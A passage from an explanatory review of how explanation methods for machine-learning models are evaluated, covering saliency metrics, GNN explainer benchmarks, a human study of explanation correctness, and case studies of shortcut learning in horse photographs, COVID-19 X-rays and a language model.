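Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used three of these scores on their silhouettes, where the reference comes from removing parts of the bird.

| Explainer | Similarity | ROC area | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
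| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |

LIME is the best of the six on ROC area and KL, and the worst on similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high ROC area to segmentation. LIME and KernelSHAP score patches, and the segmentation separates the bird from the background, so both explainers give the background little or no importance. The low similarity suggests that they do not divide the importance correctly among the parts of the bird.

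The two scores can differ widely. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 5 are beak, 15 are wing and 80 are background. The beak deserves 80% of the importance and the wing 20%, but an explainer gives every bird pixel the same positive score and every background pixel zero. The beak then gets 25% and the wing 75%, so similarity is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The ROC area is 1 because every bird pixel outranks every background pixel. The version in the table, AUC-Borji, compares relevant pixels with a random sample from the whole image. A fifth of that sample would be bird pixels, which tie with the relevant pixels, so the area would be 0.9. An explainer can therefore get a high ROC area by finding the bird, even if it doesn't identify which part of the bird matters.

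LIME's good KL score probably has a similar cause. Its patches cover the bird, while a map made pixel by pixel can leave many of the bird's pixels near zero, which KL penalizes heavily.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' explanation for the low ROC areas of the gradient-based methods is less convincing. They write that AUC-Borji penalises maps with too much importance near the centre, which they consider common among these methods. But *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016), the study of gaze prediction that also covers these three scores, describes that penalty as a property of a different version, shuffled AUC. Shuffled AUC takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other images, which are mostly central, whereas AUC-Borji takes them from anywhere. A central map can therefore do well on AUC-Borji if the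 ground truth is central too. An area near 0.5 could also arise if a map gives most pixels almost the same score, making most comparisons close to ties.

Measures do not always conflict in this way. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked models that predict where people look, a group of five measures, including ROC area and similarity, produced rankings with pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 0.98. The researchers attribute much of the remaining disagreement between measures to differences in how models handle blur, scale and the centre of the image. Patch-based and pixel-based explainers differ in similar ways.

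### Choices that can change a ranking

In the A and B example, precision differs between the two explainers only when *k* = 2. Both score 1 with *k* = 1 and 2/3 with *k* = 3. A fixed cut-off can also make a perfect score impossible. GraphXAI's experiments keep the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. If a node's neighbourhood contains 40 nodes and the true explanation is a five-node house, the explainer's output has ten nodes, so even a perfect ranking gets a Jaccard index of only 0.5.

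Selecting every feature above a fixed threshold causes a different problem. Explainers spread their scores differently, so the choice of threshold can change which explanation scores better. With a threshold of 0.1, A selects only the first feature and has a Jaccard index of 0.5, while B selects the first three and has 0.67. With a threshold of 0.035, A selects exactly the two correct features and has an index of 1, while B stays at 0.67.

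Testers must also decide how to handle negative scores. In the earlier microphone example, the speech channel got +3 and the noise channel −2. If a third channel that the model ignores gets 0, a signed ranking puts it above the noise channel. Ranking by absolute value puts the noise channel second, which is correct if the test is about which channels the model uses. But absolute values hide sign errors, such as those DeepSHAP made on the hand-built colour counter. Similarity and KL need scores that are zero or positive, so testers who use them must drop either the signs or the negative scores.

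For colour images, many explainers return separate scores for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which must then be combined. If the scores are +2, −2 and 0, adding them gives 0, adding their absolute values gives 4 and adding their squares gives 8. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and kept the one that worked best for each explainer. Squaring worked well for mass accuracy, no doubt partly because it gives large scores more weight. In the five-feature example, squaring B's scores raises its mass accuracy from 0.65 to 0.71 without changing their order.

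They also chose each explainer's settings on the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with its best reference image, but 0.27 with a black one. Choosing the best image required knowing the correct answers, which a user with an ordinary model would not have.

Similarity also depends on the resolution of the comparison and on how blurred the map is. Suppose only a bird's beak affects the output, and the reference spreads the importance evenly over the beak's 100 pixels. A map that gives all its importance to ten of those pixels has a similarity of 0.1 when compared pixel by pixel. If the tester first adds up the scores within each part, as Hesse and colleagues did, the same map has a similarity of 1. Bylinskii and colleagues found that a prediction in exactly the right place reached the highest similarity only when its blur matched that of the reference.

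#### Which cases to include

Arras and colleagues scored only questions that their network answered correctly, which was 98.2% of the simple ones, because a planted reference may not apply when the model gives a wrong answer. This leaves out the model's errors, which may be the cases a developer most wants explained. References based on interventions don't need this restriction.

Other exclusions can favour particular explainers. Arras and colleagues dropped the cases where Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, returned a map of zeros. A user who got an empty map would count it as a failure. (Grad-CAM came last on mass accuracy for these questions anyway.)

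Restricting the test to large objects reversed the ranking of two explanation methods. Over all correctly answered simple questions, Guided Backprop, a modified version of the gradient, had a mass accuracy of 0.58, and the plain gradient had 0.49. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient had 0.82 and Guided Backprop had 0.76. A benchmark's average score therefore depends on its mix of large and small objects.

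### Baselines

A score means little until the tester knows what an explainer could score without any knowledge of the model. For mass accuracy, a uniform map scores the share of the image that the correct region covers, so if the region covers 40% of the image, the baseline is 0.40. On CLEVR-XAI's complex questions, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 against the narrowest reference and 0.97 against one that included every object in the scene. Much of that gain comes from the more lenient reference, so the two scores need separate baselines.

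Similarity has no fixed chance level, unlike ROC area, where chance is always 0.5. In the gaze data that Bylinskii and colleagues studied, a uniform map had a similarity of 0.33. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list no scores for a uniform or random map, so it is hard to say how bad LIME's similarity of 0.293 is. KL can score a correct map with some pixels removed as worse than a uniform map. Bylinskii and colleagues took the correct gaze maps and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. The damaged maps still had a ROC area of 0.85, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.92, but their KL of 2.55 was worse than the uniform map's 2.09.

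One way to make scores easier to compare is to place them between the baseline and the best possible value:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

With the uninformative explainer as the baseline, A's similarity of 0.54 becomes 0.23 and B's 0.65 becomes 0.42.

An explainer should at least score better than random explanations. Agarwal and colleagues therefore include random nodes, random edges and random node features in their comparisons. On one faithfulness measure, the gradient method scored best at explaining node features, but it beat the random baseline by only 0.001. Where a benchmark accepts several answers, the same best-match rule has to apply to the random baseline and the explainers.

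Beating random scores is weak evidence, as personalised PageRank showed on the planted motifs. For images, Clark and colleagues use two edge detectors and the image itself as baselines, along with random numbers. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests its explainer, PatternLocal, on shapes placed at random positions and angles over a smoothly varying background. PatternLocal did much better than the other explainers, but no better than the edge detectors and in some comparisons worse, because the shapes have sharp outlines that edge detectors pick up easily. Since edge detectors don't use the model, a high score on that task cannot show that an explainer has learned anything from it.

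For photographs, the baselines should also include a blob in the center of the image, since the main object is often there. In the gaze data, a central blob that was almost the same for every picture predicted where people looked with a ROC area of 0.78, close to the 0.80 from using one person's gaze to predict everyone else's. Testers can also run the explainer on an untrained copy of the network. If the explainer's score hardly falls, that score depends little on what the trained network learned.

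### Variation

An explainer's average score can differ greatly from its score on a typical input. On the simple CLEVR-XAI questions, Grad-CAM's average precision was 0.17 but its median was 0.01, so on half the questions it found almost none of the correct pixels. DeepLIFT's similarity on the silhouettes averaged 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.429. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.485, so many individual scores must have been close to 0 or 1. The same table lists a standard deviation of 1.210 for KernelSHAP's similarity, which is impossible for such a score. This is probably a copying error, because the same figure appears beside KernelSHAP's KL result.

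The standard deviation describes the spread of scores across images. Judging whether a difference between averages could be chance requires the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues held back 470 silhouettes. If they scored all of them, the standard error of DeepLIFT's average is about 0.02. Its lead of 0.002 over the plain gradient is then far too small to interpret from the averages alone, while its lead of 0.087 over LIME is unlikely to be chance. Because every explainer's scores come from the same images, it is better to calculate the difference on each image and report the average and standard error of those differences.

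Explainers that use random sampling also vary from run to run. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples per silhouette, so a second run on the same bird could give a noticeably different map. Repeating the explanation with new random numbers would measure this variation. The silhouette results also don't show how explanations vary between trained networks, because they all come from one ResNet-50.

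## What the tests have found and whether it carries over

Several groups have compared the same explainers on planted motifs and on real graphs, so graphs are a good case for examining what these tests have shown and how far the results apply elsewhere.

### Eight explainers on generated graphs

The GraphXAI library by Agarwal and colleagues includes ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs together with their explanations. Its standard dataset joins about 1,200 small subgraphs of roughly 11 nodes, each built around a five-node house. A node's label depends on whether its immediate neighbourhood touches one house or two, so the GNN has to count houses. Each node also has 11 features, four of which are related to its label.

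The recorded explanation is broader than the labelling rule. The paper defines the explanation as every house node within three steps, which is as far as information can travel in the three-layer GNN. But the label depends only on houses that touch the immediate neighbourhood. If the nearest node of another house is two steps away, an explainer that correctly leaves that house out gets a lower score.

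Agarwal and colleagues compared eight explainers, four of them gradient-based, with random explanations. SubgraphX, which searches for a subgraph with a high Shapley value, did best on average. Its explanations were 145.95% more accurate than those of the other methods, or about 2.5 times as accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the best-match Jaccard index, which cannot exceed 1, so if the percentage refers to the other methods' average, that average was at most 0.41. We cannot work out SubgraphX's score from the percentage alone, since scores of 0.25 against 0.10 would give about the same lead as 0.98 against 0.40. No explainer did well on every property. Grad-CAM came second on accuracy and the plain gradient second on faithfulness, while PGExplainer's explanations changed least when the researchers altered the graph slightly.

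The explainers did much worse when the correct explanation was large. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the quarter of the input that an explainer ranked highest and compared the GNN's new prediction with the original one:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL)

KL divergence measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ, so an unchanged prediction scores 0. With houses as motifs, the eight explainers averaged 0.7476. With triangles, the score was 59.98% lower, or about 0.30.

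This score measures the GNN's response to an altered graph, so it does not show that the explainers missed the houses. The cut-off may also have contributed, because the top quarter of a 12-node neighbourhood is three nodes, enough for a whole triangle but only part of a house. The same cut-off may help explain the 0.001 margin between the best explainer of node features and random selection. A quarter of 11 features is two or three, so even a perfect explainer would discard at least one of the four informative ones.

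### Rankings that change with the task and the network

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested several explainers on planted motifs and on real data. PGExplainer did worse than its designers had reported, and scored well below GNNExplainer on both motif datasets. PGExplainer trains a second network, so its results may depend on how carefully the tester trains that network, and its designers had the most reason to train it well.

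The table gives accuracy on two motif datasets and the results of a deletion test on four real ones. The deletion columns show how far the GNN's predicted probability fell after the researchers removed the 30% of the graph that the explainer ranked highest. The Twitter and SST datasets contain sentences turned into graphs, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. BBBP contains molecules.

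| Explainer | Accuracy, BA-Shapes | Accuracy, BA-Community | Fall, Twitter | Fall, SST2 | Fall, SST5 | Fall, BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 0.924 | 0.836 | 0.193 | 0.136 | 0.181 | 0.086 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.106 |
| GNN-GI | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.259 | 0.257 | 0.203 | 0.305 |
| PGExplainer | 0.715 | 0.684 | 0.170 | 0.189 | 0.185 | 0.146 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.570 | 0.419 | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.192 | 0.304 |
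| Random selection | – | – | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.121 |

Of the five explainers, DeepLIFT is the least accurate on both motif datasets but has the second-largest fall on every real dataset. GNNExplainer is accurate on the motifs but barely beats random selection on the sentences and does worse than random on the molecules. Across the five, the rank correlation between accuracy on BA-Shapes and the fall on real data ranges from −0.3 to −0.7, depending on the dataset.

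These correlations are weak evidence because they cover only five explainers, and the datasets differ in more than whether they are synthetic or real. The GNN classifies nodes in BA-Shapes and BA-Community but whole graphs in the four real datasets. That difference seems to matter, since on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset with labels for whole graphs, removing GNNExplainer's choices lowered the probability by 0.497, compared with 0.490 for random choices.

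On BA-2Motifs, the result also depended heavily on the form of the test. When Yuan and colleagues removed the parts that PGExplainer ranked highest, the probability fell by 0.113, much less than when they removed random parts. When they kept only the top-ranked parts, it fell by 0.023, the best result of any explainer in the comparison. The parts PGExplainer found were enough for the prediction but usually not necessary for it.

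SubgraphX is missing from the accuracy columns, but it produced the largest fall on each of the four real datasets, with falls ranging from 0.235 to 0.452. It therefore led on real data as well as in GraphXAI. However, Yuan and Yu also helped to design SubgraphX, and it selects subgraphs by their effect on the model's output, which is close to what a deletion test measures.

#### Eight architectures

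Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* that Yuan and colleagues tested only one kind of GNN. Their own study covers twelve explainers, eight architectures and six datasets, and includes both node and graph classification. Among the architectures, GIN adds up the signals from a node's neighbours, their version of GraphSAGE averages them, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. MinCutPool merges nodes into clusters as it goes, so the last layer may have no separate record of the nodes in a house.

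The explainers worked well on some architectures and failed on others, so a developer who uses GAT cannot rely on a ranking obtained with GIN, even for the same dataset.

### Synthetic and real graphs

*GraphFramEx* compared how explainers ranked on synthetic and real graphs. Personalised PageRank did best on the usual synthetic datasets but poorly on real graphs, while the plain gradient did the opposite. GNNExplainer came first on a dataset of fraud at eBay. The researchers also found that earlier papers had ranked the same explainers inconsistently.

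PageRank did worse on the real graphs because it favours nearby nodes, which had helped it on the synthetic datasets. In a network of sales, the transaction that led the model to flag an account may be several steps away from it, among hundreds of closer transactions that had no effect.

The best explainer is harder to identify on real data. Real graphs have no recorded correct explanation, so GraphFramEx evaluates explanations by how the GNN responds when parts of the graph are missing. Tests of this kind give conflicting results. *GInX-Eval* (2023), which aims to keep the altered graphs similar to those the GNN was trained on, found gradient methods poor at ranking edges by importance and placed GNNExplainer among the best.

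Even "removing an edge" can be defined in more than one way, and the definition can determine whether an edge matters. In the earlier example, a layer averages the signals from one red neighbour, which sends 1, and nine grey ones, which send 0, so the average is 1/10. If the tester deletes the edge to a grey neighbour, only nine signals remain and the average rises to 1/9. If the tester keeps the edge but blocks its message, the layer still divides by ten and the average does not change.

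*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) measured how often such a choice changes the score. The experiment kept GNNExplainer's ranking of the edges fixed and ran the deletion test both ways in 11 settings, with 40 trained models each. The two scores differed by more than chance would explain in 7 of the 11 settings when the test used the GNN's raw output, and in 9 when it used the probability. Neither removal method consistently gave the higher score. A disagreement between two papers about the best explainer for real graphs may therefore come from a difference in how their code removes edges.

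### A comparison without ground truth

Some researchers no longer use planted answers. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) avoid them partly because a model may not have learned the planted rule, and partly because they want a procedure that works on private data with no reference explanation. Three of the five authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which would have a use for such a procedure.

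Their framework measures how long an explainer takes, whether it returns the same explanation twice, and how many changes in its order of importance are needed to flip the prediction. A fourth measure, pertinence, compares that order with random orders:

pertinence = (steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more than a random order) / (all steps)

The tester removes edges one at a time, or replaces features with values from a typical example of another class, and stops when the prediction flips or after 100 changes. The score is an average over many random orders, with 0.5 as the nominal chance level. Ties count as failures, so an explainer that beats the random order at four steps out of ten, ties at four and loses at two gets 0.4, although it wins twice as often as it loses.

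Nerini and colleagues applied this to eight explainers on ten tasks and produced about two million explanations. They recommend Input×Gradient (called gradient times input in earlier sections). Averaged within each type of task, its pertinence was between 0.78 and 0.94 for features and between 0.83 and 1.00 for edges, and each explanation took less than 0.03 seconds. GNNExplainer scored between 0.48 and 0.60 for edges, little better than chance. *GInX-Eval* found nearly the opposite on the ordering of edges.

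Their objection to planted answers is sound where the model has learned a rule other than the planted one, but pertinence has the weaknesses of other deletion tests. Their way of replacing features may also favour their winner, Input×Gradient, because swapping in a value from another class is usually a large change, which suits Input×Gradient better than the plain gradient. In node classification, the plain gradient scored 0.61 for features, against 0.94 for Input×Gradient.

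The recommendation is also based on a limited set of explainers. Nerini and colleagues required each one to handle all their tasks, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence. These rules excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer, so the comparison cannot show whether Input×Gradient is better than the explainer that won in GraphXAI. Their own software is proprietary, which makes the results harder for others to check. Two of the five datasets, including BA-Shapes, are synthetic, even though the comparison does not use planted answers.

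No explainer was best on everything. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found the same for counterfactual explainers, which look for a small change to the graph that would alter the prediction. Its measures included the size of the explanation and how close it was to a planted motif.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

One defence of hand-built models is that an explainer's failures on them are more informative than its successes, and this applies to planted motifs too. An explainer that misses a house motif in a graph of 25 nodes is unlikely to find an unknown pattern in a bank's network of transfers, but one that finds the house may still fail there.

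This argument assumes that good explainers, meaning those that would work on the bank's GNN, rarely fail the simple test. Otherwise, a failure is only weak evidence. As an invented example, suppose half of all explainers are good, and that good ones pass the test 95% of the time and the rest pass it 60% of the time. A pass raises the probability that an explainer is good from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. If an oddity in the test made 30% of the good explainers fail, a failure would lower the probability only to 43%, and a pass would raise it only to 54%.

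#### Whether the test was unnatural

DeepLIFT may be a good explainer that failed on BA-Shapes because of the dataset's node features. Removing its choices there lowered the probability by only 0.041, compared with 0.188 for random choices, yet it did well on the sentences and molecules. Yuan and colleagues attribute these uneven results to DeepLIFT being designed for images rather than graphs. But every node in their synthetic datasets, including BA-Shapes, has the same features, a list of ones, while each word in the sentence graphs has 768 numbers describing it. An explainer that relies on feature values has little information to use when all the values are identical. A developer who rejected DeepLIFT because of BA-Shapes would have lost one of the better explainers for sentences, if the deletion test is a fair guide.

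A tester can check whether this objection explains a given failure. If identical features are to blame, giving the nodes varied but irrelevant features should improve DeepLIFT's score. If the score stays low, identical features are much less likely to be the cause. Showing that another explainer passes on the same trained model also helps, because it means the answer could be recovered from that model. Without either check, a single low score is weak grounds for rejecting a method.

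#### Whether better generators make success more informative

Testers can answer the criticism that generated data is too simple by making it resemble real data. Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen for this purpose. It has settings for the number and size of the subgraphs, how densely they connect, how many features are informative and how clearly those features separate the classes. Another setting controls whether linked nodes tend to be alike, as friends in a social network often are. A bank could measure some of these properties in its own network and generate graphs to match. Doing well across the whole plausible range of settings would be stronger evidence that an explainer works on the bank's network than doing well on BA-Shapes.

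Some evidence suggests that this helps. Explanations were 55.98% more faithful when linked nodes were alike than when they were unlike. A test on the wrong kind of graph could therefore mislead the bank, and the generator lets the bank choose the right kind. *GraphFramEx* also reports that the newer synthetic benchmarks by Faber and colleagues, designed to avoid the pitfalls described earlier, agree with real data. So the failure of BA-Shapes to predict results elsewhere may be due to its particular design rather than to synthetic tests in general.

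But the designer still has to invent the rule for the label. ShapeGGen can imitate the shape of a bank's network, but its labels always depend on counting motifs, and XAI-Bench labeled its imitation wines with a simple fitted model. The bank needs an explainer because it does not know what rule its own GNN follows. If that rule combines features as XOR does, high scores on a counting task are weak evidence that the explainer will find it. Agarwal and colleagues found that explainers were more faithful on synthetic graphs than on real ones. The bank could reduce the uncertainty by planting several rules in the same imitation network and treating an explainer as unproven if it passes on only some of them.

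### Whether higher accuracy helps people

A benchmark can show that one explainer is more accurate than another, but not that it helps people understand the model better. Earlier studies mostly tested this by showing people explanations from different methods and checking whether those with higher correctness scores helped more. One such study of images, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link, and on some datasets the more correct explanations were associated with worse understanding. Such results are hard to interpret because the methods' maps also differ in appearance, and because people can often recognise what is in a picture without any explanation.

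Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly controlled how correct the explanations were. They generated 200-point curves by adding a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) to a random walk. The random walk had bumps of similar size, so the relevant one was hard to pick out by eye. A heatmap over the curve showed where a supposed AI had found its evidence, but not whether that evidence was a peak or a valley. The researchers assigned the answers by the class rule instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation exactly.

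The researchers made an explanation less correct by moving the highlighted region sideways. At 85% correctness, they moved it four or five points, so 85% of it still covered the true location. At 55%, they moved it 13 or 14 points. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in every condition, with some noise added to resemble a real explainer's output.

The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, being told after each whether they were right, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

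| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and nobody in those two groups got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 in accuracy to a gain of 0.017. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a loss of 0.10 or more.

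Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more harm. The data fit this, but they also fit a steady decline that levels off as participants approach guessing. The estimated losses for the first two steps were similar, at 0.066 and 0.081, and by 70% participants were already so close to guessing that their performance could not fall much further. The study also had no group without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

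Even with fully correct explanations, many participants stayed near chance. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule afterwards. A heatmap shows participants where to look, but they still have to work out what matters there. Participants' opinions of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they had done. At 55% correctness, where the average score was close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% correctness.

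These results give some support to ground-truth tests, since large errors in an explanation did make people worse at predicting what the model would do. They give less support to choosing an explainer because of a small lead in a benchmark. We don't know how large a lead would matter, because the experiment covered only one kind of error on one simple task. Real explainers may scatter importance across the input instead of shifting it sideways, and that may mislead people more or less.

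The simulated AI also always followed the rule that determined the true class, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. With the tumour X-rays, a correct saliency map would highlight the small cross, and a doctor might dismiss the map as wrong or notice that the network was using a shortcut. Baer and colleagues propose a further experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show how people react in such cases.

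## What a qualitative case study can establish

In a qualitative case study, a person inspects one or a few explanations of an ordinary model and judges them by looking, without a numerical score or a known correct answer to compare them with. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the researchers had set the correctness of the heatmaps before participants saw them.

Suppose an analyst at the bank wants to check the loan model this way. She first has to choose cases, which she could do by drawing ten refusals at random, taking the ten that led to complaints, or browsing until something looks odd. She then decides whether to display the top three features or all of them, and whether to include their signs. Seeing the applicant's file and the model's answer can help her notice that a feature makes no sense, but it can also lead her to accept an interpretation because it fits what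 she expected.

Finally, she draws a conclusion about the model ("it relies on postcodes"), the data ("postcodes stand in for income in our records") or the explainer ("LIME works well here"). In papers that introduce an explainer, the intended conclusion is usually about the explainer. That kind is the hardest to support by inspection, because a plausible list may be wrong.

### Three uses

A case study can suggest a hypothesis, show that something happens at least once, or refute a universal claim.

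If the analyst sees a postcode at the top of one list, she has a hypothesis to test. The case doesn't need to be typical, and if the explanation is wrong, she has lost only the time the test took. The list alone doesn't show that the model relied on the postcode, even in this case. To check, she could change only the applicant's postcode and run the model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the postcode affected that decision, even if the explainer is generally unreliable. That result would also refute the claim that the model never uses postcodes, but she still wouldn't know whether it uses them in 1% of refusals or in 90%.

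Case studies are particularly good for finding faults that nobody anticipated. An analyst reading explanations of a real model may come across a column she had forgotten was in the table, whereas a synthetic benchmark can reveal only problems its designer imagined.

### The source tag in the horse photographs

The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). It compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "person", "car" and "horse". One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were highly accurate.

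The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the model until each pixel has a score. The scores add up to the output. For some horse photographs, the neural network's heatmap was concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was concentrated on the lower left corner, where a line of text named the photograph's source. The researchers then checked the dataset and found this tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures and saw that it was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed it before, and test accuracy could not reveal it because the test photographs had the same tags.

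The Fisher-vector classifier's reliance on the tag was still only a hypothesis, since LRP could have been wrong. To test it, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. They also pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher-vector classifier had labelled correctly, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

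Both tests use altered images, which caused trouble for the deletion tests described earlier, but their design deals with much of that problem. If cutting out a corner had only made the pictures strange, the neural network might have performed worse too. Strangeness might make a classifier less sure that a Ferrari is a car, but it would be very unlikely to produce "horse", the one answer the hypothesis predicted. The tests don't depend on LRP, so they would show that the classifier uses the tag even if LRP were unreliable on every other picture. They therefore show that LRP was right about the tag in these pictures but provide little evidence of its accuracy elsewhere.

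Researchers call this sort of reliance on an unintended cue Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was responding to its questioners' facial expressions.

#### A fault that inspection missed

Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the better model. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

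The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it with a method called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at examples from each group. On the horse pictures, SpRAy separated four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the source tag in upright photographs, and detecting it in wide ones. A person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious, but no longer has to find it by chance.

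### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Domeniconi and colleagues' example of tumour X-rays marked with a small cross closely resembles a case from real research. In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way to find out what the networks were detecting (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

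The training data gave them reason to be suspicious. The 408 images of patients with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 images of patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

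This loss showed that something was wrong, but not what. Saliency maps gave more specific clues. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a second kind of network to turn images without COVID-19 into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically reasonable ways, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

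To test the markers, they swapped them between one positive and one negative image and measured the change in log odds. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images, and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random patches.

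| Change to the image | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Change in odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

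(The last column follows from the *p*-values in the paper, which are (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) for *r* larger effects among *n* patches.)

The random patches are needed as a control because pasting anything into an X-ray makes it unusual. Unusualness alone can't explain why a marker changes the output far more than almost any other patch. But the *p*-values compare patches within particular images. They are strong evidence that the markers matter in that pair of images, but they don't measure the share of patients for whom the markers matter. To show a wider effect, DeGrave and colleagues had to rely on the loss of performance across the whole Spanish dataset. They also checked two other explanations for this loss. Simpler models did no better on the new data, and the loss remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

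Their further conclusion, that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease, is less well supported. Half of the performance disappeared on the new data. The researchers showed that some possible shortcuts, such as the patient's position, are present in both datasets and could account for part of the remaining half, but they did not measure how large that part was. Even so, a model can pass a test at a new hospital while relying on a shortcut that works there too.

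A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes a routine check for shortcuts in a dataset. It uses models each built to respond to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is present in the data. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check can find only the shortcuts it has models for, so it doesn't replace looking at individual cases.

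### Case studies of a language model

Much current work of this kind looks inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Single neurons in language models tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output. They then removed the less important parts and grouped related features by hand.

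The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or added features in the original and observed the effect. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the results, which kept them from adjusting their interpretation to fit. They note that some effects on other features match the graph automatically because of how they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

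In one case, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have first identified the state. The graph contained both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a path through Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and added California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step influences the answer on this prompt, and it refutes the claim that the model answers such questions only by recalling a memorised sentence.

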